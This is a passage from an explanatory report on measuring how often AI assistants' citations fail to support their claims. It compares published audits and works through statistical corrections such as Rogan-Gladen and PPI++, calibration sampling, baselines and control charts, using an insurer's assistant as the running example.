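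In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited the same product on medical questions and found far more errors. In September 2026 they put 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, to Google. They used a classifier called HallOumi to compare the overviews' statements with the cited pages. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements it could check. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

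The 56.7% is based on only about half of the 24,060 statements. It excludes 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. If these count as failures, as Liu and colleagues count them, recall is about 40%. The 56.7% also excludes 2,618 statements that cited at least one page the software couldn't read and had no support on the pages it could. Adding just these would give a share between 47% and 64%, depending on how many of them the unread pages supported.

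### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation arises because the audits count different things. The table applies the rules of five audits to the insurer's answer with five claims and six citations.

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Insurer's answer | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A claim that its own citations don't fully support | 2 of 5 claims (40%) | 48.5% |
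| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | A citation that doesn't support its claim | 2 of 6 citations (33%) | 21% to 69% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | A cited claim that its own citations don't support | 1 of 4 cited claims (25%) | 43.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | A claim that no page cited anywhere in the answer supports | 1 of 5 claims (20%) | 11.0% |
| EBU | An answer with a significant sourcing problem | Probably 1 of 1 answers (100%) | 31% |

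The same answer could therefore have a failure rate of 20% or 100%. The claim about insurance claims and refunds fails under Liu and colleagues' rule because it has no citation, but passes under Xu and colleagues' rule because the answer cites the cancellation page elsewhere. Agnoli and colleagues count it separately. The unit makes a large difference in Xu and colleagues' results, where 11.0% of claims failed but 58.1% of overviews had at least one failed claim.

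The two audits of Google's overviews reported very different rates of unsupported health claims. The rate was 5.2% in Xu and colleagues' health category, which included only 74 overviews, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated 43.3% for cited health statements. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder. Half of them were longer than 31 words, whereas Xu and colleagues used trending searches. But difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Before the correction, HallOumi classified 52.2% of statements as supported on the simplest questions and 46.3% on the most complex ones. Limiting the sample to shorter questions did not change the main results either.

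The checkers probably explain more. Human reviewers found support for 67% of 100 statements from Agnoli and colleagues, while HallOumi found support for 54%. Correcting for this strictness raised the overall estimate from 47.1% to 56.7%, but with only 100 reviewed statements, the 95% interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%.

Xu and colleagues' language model may instead have accepted too many claims. It matched the human verdict on 98 of 100 claims, but it had labeled only 20 of the 100 as clearly supported, a label that covers 85% of the full set. If the model wrongly passes a few percent of claims, a sample of 20 could easily miss those errors. The human reviewers also worked from the references the model had selected, which makes agreement more likely than if they had searched all the pages themselves. Neither study ran both checkers on the same overviews, so the size of the effect is unknown.

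Human auditors disagree too. When three of Liu and colleagues' annotators judged the same 250 answers, pairs of them agreed at least 82% of the time on each type of judgment. But most answers in the audit were judged by only one person. An operator comparing two audits should use the same counting rule and checker for both, and have two people independently judge a sample of claims from each.

### Whether the source is sound

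A cited page can load and support the claim but still be a poor source. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were providing content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often assistants cite AI-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It labeled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-written. If none of the pages they couldn't read were AI-written, the share of all links would be about 12%. Pangram makes some mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate. The risk is that an assistant repeats a claim another model made up, and the citation makes it look verified.

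Studies seem to disagree about the credibility of the sources cited in Google's overviews. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings of news sites. The overviews' sources averaged 0.732, and the links on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.611. Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews' sources did slightly worse than ordinary results on four of six criteria for health pages, such as disclosing funding and giving dates.

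The comparison groups partly explain this. Agnoli and colleagues used only the top five results, while about half of the first-page links in Xu and colleagues' data led to social media and similar sites. When Xu and colleagues also used only the top five, the difference almost disappeared (0.734 for the overviews and 0.740 for the ordinary results), and the top result alone was more credible than the overviews' sources.

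Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so citing more credible sources would not be enough to make an assistant's citations accurate. For the insurer, which cites only its own pages, a sound source is one that is up to date and applies to the customer's policy.

### Whether the model used the page it cites

A model can write "£35" from its training and then attach a page that contains the same fee. Some systems add citations afterwards by design. Liu and colleagues mention a 2022 method that takes a finished answer, searches for evidence, and edits the answer to match and cite what it finds. These citations still let readers check a claim, so they count fully toward recall and precision. But if the insurer raises its fee to £45 and updates the page, a model that reads the page should give the new fee, while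 one that relies on its training may still answer "£35" and link to a page that contradicts it.

Agnoli and colleagues found indirect signs that Google's overviews might not depend much on their citations. They had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The scores for accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of supported statements. Overviews without citations scored about the same on average (40.4%) as those with citations (39.2%). One would expect these results if the model wrote from its training and added citations later. But the cited pages may also have been out of date or at odds with medical consensus, in which case following them closely would not have improved the scores. Agnoli and colleagues note that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

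Martinez argues that a proper test must compare answers with and without the source. Another option is to change the source's contents. *ClashEval*, a 2024 experiment that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe, gave models retrieved text with wrong information. The models followed the text over their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. The retrieved text therefore often determines the answer, but in the other cases a citation to it would have misrepresented where the answer came from.

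The insurer could run a similar test on a private copy of its knowledge base. It would change the fee on the cancellation page from £35 to £52 and ask the assistant about it ten times. If the replies switch to £52, the model is taking the fee from the page. If they stay at £35 and still cite the cancellation page, the figure came from the model's training or from another page with the old fee. To rule out another page, the insurer would need to change the fee everywhere it appears. Deleting the page is less informative, because the assistant may then decline to answer. Outside auditors can't alter the pages that a public assistant searches, which may be why none of the audits in the table included such a test.

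## Turning detector flags into an error rate with a margin of error

The share of answers that a detector flags can be twice the share that are unsupported. Suppose 4% of the insurer's answers are unsupported, and its judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. In 1,000 answers, excluding abstentions, the judge flags 32 of the 40 unsupported ones and 48 of the 960 supported ones. The flag rate is therefore 8.0%, and only 40% of the flags are correct.

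If the true error rate doubled to 8%, the flag rate would rise only to 11.0%. If the assistant made no errors, the flag rate would still be 5%.

False alarms matter more as errors get rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often people see posts that break its rules. If one view in 1,000 is of such a post, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, as long as the model still catches enough violations.

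### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that works backwards from the share of positive tests. Let f be the flag rate, e the true error rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the flag rate is

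f = Se × e + (1 − Sp) × (1 − e).

Collecting the terms that contain e gives

f = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × e,

and solving for e gives

e = (f + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

For the insurer, this is (0.080 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 ÷ 0.75, which recovers the true rate of 4%. A flag rate of 11.0% gives 8%.

The numerator is the flag rate minus 5%, the flag rate an error-free assistant would have. The denominator is Youden's J, which measures detector quality and equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. Dividing by J corrects for the fact that flag rates understate changes in the error rate.

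An operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which contains answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Small mistakes in the specificity estimate have a large effect on the corrected error rate. If the insurer measured its judge's specificity as 93% instead of 95%, its corrected error rate would fall from 4% to 1.4%. At 97% the corrected rate would be 6.5%, and at 91% the formula would give a negative number, which the insurer would have to report as zero.

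Pinterest does not always apply the correction. Dobi and colleagues suggest using it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The insurer's false-positive rate is 5%, more than half of its flag rate, so the uncorrected rate is unusable.

### Calculating the margin of error

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. They estimate the share of answers that are correct, so they count a "correct" verdict as positive. Their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, which is the specificity of a detector that flags bad ones, and their specificity is that detector's sensitivity. Copying their formula without swapping the two gives the wrong error rate.

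Written for flags, their variance is

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + e² × Se(1 − Se)/u + (1 − e)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/s] ÷ J²,

where n is the number of judged answers, and u and s are the numbers of unsupported and supported answers in the calibration set. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose the judge has checked 5,000 of the insurer's answers and flagged 400. The calibration set has 400 supported answers, of which the judge passed 380, and 100 unsupported ones, of which it flagged 80.

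| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, from 5,000 answers | 0.0000147 | 12% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 answers | 0.0000026 | 2% |
| Specificity, from 400 answers | 0.0001094 | 86% |

The terms add up to 0.000127. Dividing by J² (0.5625) gives 0.000225, and the square root of that is 0.015. The margin is 1.96 × 0.015, or 2.9 percentage points, so the insurer's error rate is about 4%, plus or minus 2.9 points.

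Specificity contributes most of the uncertainty because it determines how many false alarms to subtract, and 96% of the answers could produce one. Judging 50,000 answers instead of 5,000 would barely help, reducing the margin only to 2.8 points. Increasing the number of supported answers in the calibration set from 400 to 1,600 would reduce it to 1.7 points.

Lee and colleagues' full method also adjusts for small samples, for example by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to calculate sensitivity and specificity. With these adjustments, the insurer's interval runs from 0.7% to 6.8%. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels, their intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.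 The insurer's raw result would be 8.0% plus or minus 0.8 percentage points, a narrow interval that misses the true rate of 4%.

### Adding the judge to human labels

The insurer could instead estimate the rate without the judge, by having people label 500 answers chosen at random. If 20 were unsupported, the estimate would be 4%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500), or 1.7 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction also used 500 human labels, but its margin was wider, at 2.9 points.

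A more efficient method starts from the random human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed it from an earlier technique called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. For an error rate, the formula is

estimate = human error rate + λ × (flag rate on the unlabelled answers − flag rate on the labelled answers).

The judge helps show whether the human-labeled sample was unusual. Suppose annotators find 25 unsupported answers in 500, or 5.0%. The judge flags 9.6% of the same 500 answers but only 8.0% of 5,000 others, which suggests that the sample contains more errors than usual. If λ is 0.36, the estimate becomes 5.0 + 0.36 × (8.0 − 9.6), or 4.4%. The judge's false alarms largely cancel because they affect both flag rates.

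The weight λ determines how much the judge counts. A value of 0 ignores it, and a value of 1 gives the original PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the best value for yes-or-no verdicts is

λ = [n ÷ (n + m)] × J × e(1 − e) ÷ [f(1 − f)],

where n is the number of answers with only a judge's verdict and m the number with human labels. For the insurer, this gives 0.36. The table compares the resulting margins when the true error rate is 4%, each method uses 500 human labels, and the judge has also checked 5,000 other answers where needed.

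| Method | Choice of answers for human labelling | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 400 supported, 100 unsupported | ±2.9 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | Random | ±2.2 points |
| Human labels alone | Random | ±1.7 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.36) | Random | ±1.5 points |

The original PPI gives a wider margin of error than using the human labels without a judge. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this can happen when the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the human labels. Here the variance is 0.074 and twice the covariance is 0.058. PPI++ avoids the problem by giving the judge less weight, and its margin is about what the insurer would get from 680 human labels without a judge.

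The 1.5 points are a best case in which the insurer knows the right λ. In practice it has to estimate λ from the same 500 labels, only about 20 of which are for unsupported answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their method as essentially never worse than human labels alone, but the guarantee is for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPI++ does worse than human labels alone if the judge's verdicts correlate too weakly with them, and that the correlation needed depends on the number of labels. The insurer's judge has a correlation of 0.54 with its annotators.

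A judge that is no more accurate than the assistant it checks can't greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that methods of this kind can at most halve that number when the judge and assistant are equally accurate. The insurer's assistant is right 96% of the time and its judge 94.4%, so a reduction of about a quarter is unsurprising.

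### When each method works best

When people have labelled a random sample of the answers under study, PPI++ is usually the best choice of the three. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI++ has a smaller variance than the original PPI, which has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, using human labels for 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals for the win rate had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which makes the Rogan-Gladen intervals almost useless because a win rate can only range from 0 to 1.

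The Rogan-Gladen correction can estimate the error rate more precisely than human labels alone, but only with a very accurate judge. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate the judge must be, assuming a large calibration set and an unlimited supply of judged answers. If half of the answers are wrong and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to have any advantage. At the insurer's error rate of 4%, both would have to be about 97%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

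The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when the human labels are old. Suppose the insurer labelled 500 answers in March, when its error rate was 4%, and the rate has since risen to 8%. The flag rate has risen from 8.0% to 11.0%. PPI++ with the March labels gives 4 + 0.36 × (11.0 − 8.0), or 5.1%, and so misses most of the increase in errors. Rogan-Gladen gives 8%, because it takes only sensitivity and specificity from the old labels.

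Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that PPI++ needs a λ of 1/J to work with labels from a different period or system, which turns it into Rogan-Gladen. For the insurer, 1/J is 1.33, which gives 4 + 1.33 × 3.0 = 8%. The larger λ removes the bias but increases random error.

This works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. They may have changed if the new errors are harder to spot, the answers are longer, or the judge has been updated. In any of these cases, the insurer needs a new calibration set.

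A compromise is to restrict the estimates of sensitivity and specificity to ranges calculated from the labelled answers, which are wide when there are few labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, then find the error rate, sensitivity and specificity that together best fit the human labels and the judge's verdicts. The restriction can introduce some bias but makes the estimate less erratic. Their method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best existing method. The improvements were largest when human labels were scarce.

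### Weak judges and shared calibration sets

The Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable when J is small, because it divides every sampling error by J. The best judge on TRIVIA+ had a J of only 0.53. If the insurer used that judge with the same calibration set of 400 supported and 100 unsupported answers, the margin would be 8.4 points around an estimate of 4%. PPI++ would give the judge little weight, and the margin would be about 1.7 points, the same as for human labels alone.

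Comparing two assistants is riskier than measuring one. If an operator saves money by calibrating the judge on one assistant and applying the results to both, the estimated difference in error rates is the difference in flag rates divided by J, the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. Like a comparison of raw flag rates, this estimate can mislead if the judge makes mistakes at different rates on the two assistants' answers.

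Suppose the insurer's current assistant has an error rate of 4% and a new one has 3%. The new one writes longer answers, on which the judge's specificity is 93% instead of 95%. The judge flags 9.2% of its answers, and the old calibration converts this to an error rate of 5.6%, so the new assistant looks worse than the current one even though it makes fewer errors.

Fiedler found a much larger reversal in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Mistral Large judged whether each model's reasoning, shown without the final answer, led to the right option. Fiedler took the correct answers from the answer key and used a third of the 717 questions as the calibration set.

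Gemma answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen answered 71.8%. But in the calibration set, the judge accepted only 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 98.8% of Qwen's. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The interval for Gemma included zero, so the judge may have been no better than guessing on Gemma's answers.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
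|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying Qwen's calibration to Gemma made the raw result worse. The judge accepted 69.9% of Gemma's test answers, but the shared calibration turned this into an estimated accuracy of 24.4%, less than a third of the true figure. The interval for the difference between the models was entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate calibrations avoided this false confidence, but their interval was too wide to use. PPI++ identified the better model with the same number of human labels as the shared calibration, but it exaggerated the difference, and its interval excluded the true value.

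Checking J for each system would have revealed the problem, because J differed between the two models by 0.29, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.46. But a shared calibration can still mislead when the interval for that difference includes zero, as it did on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions. Gemma's true accuracy there was only 0.3 points higher than the other model's, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

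Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and stating whether the compared systems share a calibration set. The case is extreme, and the judge was checking exam reasoning instead of comparing answers with passages, but it is another reason for the insurer to label answers from both assistants before comparing them. Comparisons between languages or customer groups also need labelled answers from each group if the judge is less accurate for some of them.

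### Choosing answers for the calibration set

A random sample contains few unsupported answers when the error rate is low. At an error rate of 4%, the insurer would have to label about 2,500 answers to find 100 unsupported ones. It would then hardly need the judge, because those labels alone would give a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points.

Looking for unsupported answers only among the flagged ones is faster but inflates the estimate of sensitivity. If all 100 unsupported answers came from the judge's flags, the judge would appear to have caught 100% of the errors. Customer complaints are also a poor source, since people complain only about the errors they notice. Errors that the insurer plants may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

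A better method is to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers, and then weight each group by its share of all answers:

error rate = flagged share × error rate among flagged + unflagged share × error rate among unflagged.

The judge flagged 400 of the insurer's 5,000 answers. Suppose people label 150 of these and find 60 unsupported, then label 350 of the other 4,600 and find 3 unsupported. The estimated error rate is 0.08 × 60/150 + 0.92 × 3/350, or 4.0%. The margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, smaller than for any method in the earlier table with the same 500 labels. But the estimate for the unflagged answers depends on only three unsupported answers, and finding one more would raise the overall estimate by 0.26 points. The insurer should therefore use an interval designed for small counts.

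The same weights are needed to calculate sensitivity and specificity. Without them, the judge would seem to catch 60 of 63 errors (95% sensitivity) and pass 347 of 437 supported answers (79% specificity). The weighted figures are 80% and 95%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give a negative error rate if it used the unweighted figures.

An operator who has a risk score for each answer can use it to set that answer's chance of being sampled, instead of sampling from just two groups. Pinterest gives posts a higher chance of selection if they have more views or a higher risk score, and weights each sampled post by the inverse of that chance. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score increased the share of violations in the samples by 6 to 11 times. But relying too heavily on the score widens the margin of error. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power produced intervals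 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines groups with weighted selection inside each group, which gives some protection when the scores are unreliable.

If the insurer uses the Rogan-Gladen correction, it should label many more supported answers than unsupported ones. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to find out which kind of error the judge makes more often, then using a formula to divide the remaining labels. For the insurer, the formula gives about 426 supported answers and 74 unsupported ones, close to the 400 and 100 in the example. An equal split of 250 each would widen the margin of error from 2.9 to 3.6 points. For the same reason, Pinterest bases the size of its validation samples on the number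 of posts without violations.

The result is trustworthy because the answers people check are chosen at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that were biased, made similar mistakes or all failed on the same 8% of cases. The method's intervals remained valid because people checked a random selection of cases. The quality of the judges affected only how many human labels the method needed.

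### Labelling the answers

The annotators should see the question, the answer and the exact passages the assistant received, but not the judge's verdict, which could influence theirs. They also need to know whether they are checking faithfulness or factuality. Valjakka and colleagues wanted factuality labels, so they let annotators consult outside sources when the reference answer did not settle whether a claim was true. If an annotator did that for the insurer, they might confirm on its website that customers can cancel by phone, and then pass an answer that the retrieved passages don't support.

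Written rules for difficult cases can make labels much more consistent. *PRISM* (2026), a study of recovering a model's instructions from its internal signals, used human labels to check for invented instructions. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.53 at first. The researchers then clarified the difference between an unsupported addition and an acceptable paraphrase, and kappa reached 0.75 on a second set. The annotators settled the remaining disagreements together to produce the final labels. A similar revision to the judge's prompt raised the judge's agreement with those labels from 0.44 to 0.71.

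The insurer should use one set of answers to improve the judge's prompt and a different set to calibrate the judge. If it keeps changing the prompt until the judge does well on the calibration set, the measured sensitivity and specificity will be higher than the judge achieves on new answers.

Annotators' false alarms can also inflate a low error rate. If they wrongly mark 1% of supported answers as unsupported, a true rate of 4% is measured as nearly 5%, and labelling more answers does not remove the error. A majority vote of three annotators would reduce these mistakes to about 0.03% of supported answers if each annotator's mistakes were independent. In practice, the benefit is smaller because annotators tend to find the same answers confusing. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers scored 2.7 and 3.4 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer in the two policy areas tested.

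## Choosing a baseline and watching live traffic for change

An error rate of 4% is hard to interpret without a baseline. The insurer could compare it with the assistant's earlier error rate, or with the rate for the same model without documents, a rival system, or its own staff.

| Baseline | Question it helps to answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own earlier rate | Has the assistant got better or worse? | The judge or the questions may also have changed |
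| The same model without retrieval | Is it worth searching the documents? | Without passages, there is no faithfulness to measure |
| A rival system | Should we switch? | The judge may make different mistakes on the rival's answers |
| Human work | Is the assistant as reliable as our staff? | Few employers know how often their staff are wrong |

The assistant's own earlier rate of unsupported answers is the best baseline for routine monitoring, because fewer things differ between the two measurements. It does not show whether a rate of 4% is acceptable, though, and an assistant that has always been poor will look stable.

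Comparing an assistant with the same model without retrieval requires measuring factuality, and the result can depend on which errors are counted. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations, adding web search to GPT-5.2 cut one failure rate from 28.1% to 6.4%, but another only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

A rival system usually can't search the insurer's private documents, so a fair test has to give it the same documents or use questions that can be answered from public pages. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has released one such set of questions, CitizenQuery-UK, which tests language models on British government services. The institute plans to refresh the questions regularly. That keeps them current, but an operator would then have to rerun the older systems, because scores on different questions are not comparable.

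### How often human citations fail

The best human baseline comes from people doing the same task. *WebGPT* (2021), an early study of a model that could search the web, reports that the model was about as factually accurate as human demonstrators on the same questions. The insurer could mix its call-center staff's written replies with the assistant's and have annotators check both without knowing who wrote which.

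Many studies have measured the accuracy of citations in medical journals. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared 32,074 statements with their cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements misrepresented their source in some way (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of these errors were major, or 8.0% of all statements. In one major error, a paper stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the condition. In a minor one, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became "42 patients".

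The rate has not improved since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, so an operator could make almost any assistant look good by choosing a suitable human study as the baseline.

The 16.9% is not directly comparable with the 2023 audit of AI search engines, in which about a quarter of citations did not support their statement. The medical total includes slips in small details. In some studies it also includes citing a review article instead of the original research, a practice that an audit of an assistant would normally accept. None of the medical studies counted statements that should have had a citation but lacked one, so their results resemble citation precision and do not measure recall.

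A change in counting can also look like progress, as the history of this estimate shows. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had put the total error rate at 25.4%. Many of the underlying studies reported how many references they checked but not how many statements cited them. Authors cite each reference about 1.6 times on average, so dividing errors by references inflates the rate. The 2025 analysis estimated the missing numbers of statements. When Baethge and Jergas applied the same method to the 28 studies in the 2015 review, the old rate fell to 17.0%, almost the same as the 2025 rate.

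### What to record with a baseline

If the insurer's rate rises from 4% to 6%, it needs to know what else has changed since the first measurement. It should therefore store five things with every error rate:

- the model's version and settings
- the prompt
- the search index, including the documents, the way software split them and the number of passages retrieved
- the judge's model, version and prompt
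- the mix of questions, because more questions on a hard topic raise the rate even if the assistant stays the same

The insurer should also record how it counts abstentions and whether the rate is per claim or per answer. According to the blogger Karo Zieminski, OpenAI's own results show that GPT-5.5's individual claims are right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contain an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer, so a per-claim baseline would show a clear gain and a per-answer baseline almost none.

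Large developers have trouble keeping measurements comparable too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document about the model's tests and risks, warns that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because graders, data and policies change. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly.

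### The monitoring loop

Official guidance is still limited. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, covers three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It describes best practices as "nascent" and lists open problems instead of recommending a procedure. Workshop participants wanted to know how to set a baseline, how far a system may deviate before someone intervenes, and what to do about anomalies. The report also notes that correct answers to check against are often late, costly or unavailable.

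The insurer can combine the methods covered so far into a weekly routine. It first logs each question, the passages in the prompt and the answer. Databricks' *Introduction to evaluation & monitoring RAG applications*, a software company's guide, recommends logging the retrieval step so that staff can tell whether a poor answer came from the search or from the model. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) notes that most existing tools focus on the model and its prompts and offer little help with retrieval. The logs may contain health or payment details, so the insurer should remove personal information before annotators see the logs.

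Next, the insurer draws two samples. One is a random sample of 5,000 answers, which the judge checks to produce the weekly flag rate. The other contains answers that are more likely to be wrong or harmful, such as those that quote an amount or follow a failed search. The second sample is useful for finding faults, but combining it with the first inflates the error rate. If 100 of 500 risky answers and 200 of 5,000 random ones are unsupported, the pooled rate is 5.5% instead of 4%. The insurer should keep the samples separate or weight each answer by its chance of selection.

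People then label random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged answers. With 125 labels a week, the insurer would have 500 every four weeks, enough to estimate a corrected monthly error rate with a margin of about one percentage point. The weekly flag rate gives an earlier but rougher warning.

Finally, the insurer compares the results with the baseline and investigates any change. Staff can read a few dozen of the newly flagged answers with their passages and sort them by cause: a missing document, a bad search, a misreading or a false alarm by the judge. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a similar mix of automated and human checks for an assistant that answers questions from British government guidance. Automated judges test each planned change, experts review conversation logs, and live monitoring sends suspect answers to people. The team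 says its improvements came from reading the outputs closely as well as from the metrics.

### Why complaints and ratings are weak measures

A customer who asks about the cancellation fee usually doesn't know what it is. If the assistant confidently answers "£20" when the fee is £35, the customer has no reason to press the thumbs-down button. Another customer may press it after getting the correct answer because they don't like the fee. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only if they are unhappy.

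Suppose customers give bad ratings to 10% of unsupported answers and 2% of supported ones. At an error rate of 4%, 5,000 answers would receive 116 bad ratings, only 20 of them for unsupported answers. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the total would rise to 132, and the insurer could easily mistake that 14% increase for chance.

User ratings of the British government's assistant have hardly changed while its measured accuracy has improved. In an early pilot, 70% of users found it useful and 65% were satisfied, according to Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 73% and 64% for a later version, by which time accuracy had risen from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The later survey seems to have had only 45 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points,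 so a real change in satisfaction might not have shown up.

Users who trust the organization can also miss errors. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of wrong answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name. An insurer's customers may also trust its official help page. Complaints are still worth reading, because a single one can expose a fault that affects hundreds of people, but their number is a poor substitute for an error rate.

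### Control charts and sample sizes

The weekly flag rate varies by chance even when nothing has changed. A control chart plots it between two limits that chance alone would rarely cross. For a flag rate f measured on n answers, the standard deviation is

σ = √(f(1 − f) ÷ n).

The insurer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so a true error rate of 4% produces a flag rate of 8%. With 5,000 judged answers a week, the standard deviation (σ) of the weekly flag rate is 0.38 percentage points. Factories have traditionally set the limits three standard deviations from the baseline, which here gives 6.8% and 9.2%. If the assistant stays the same, the flag rate will fall outside these limits by chance in about one week in 370.

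If the true error rate rises to 6%, the flag rate will average 9.5% and have about an 80% chance of crossing the chart's limit in the first week. If the error rate rises only to 5%, the flag rate will average 8.75% and have about a 16% chance of crossing the limit each week, so the insurer would take six weeks on average to detect the change. A flag rate below 6.8% deserves attention too, because the judge may be passing answers it should flag.

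The formula assumes that answers are independent. But one faulty page can lead the assistant to give hundreds of customers the same wrong answer in the same week, so the flag rate will vary more than the formula predicts. Once the insurer has several months of results, it should check whether the limits match the variation it has seen.

To compare two periods, such as March and April, the insurer needs enough answers from each. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, the number per period is

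n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

For human labels, p₁ and p₂ are true error rates. For judged answers they are flag rates, which makes the gap smaller.

| True change in error rate | Human labels per period | Change in flag rate | Judged answers per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 5% | 6,730 | 8.0% to 8.75% | 21,390 |
| 4% to 6% | 1,860 | 8.0% to 9.5% | 5,560 |
| 4% to 8% | 550 | 8.0% to 11.0% | 1,490 |

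Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% therefore takes about three times as many judged answers as human labels. Judged answers usually still cost less in total, because each one is so much cheaper. At one cent each, 5,560 of them cost about $56. With a weaker judge, such as the best one tested on TRIVIA+, the insurer would need about 30,200 judged answers to detect the same rise.

### Slow drift

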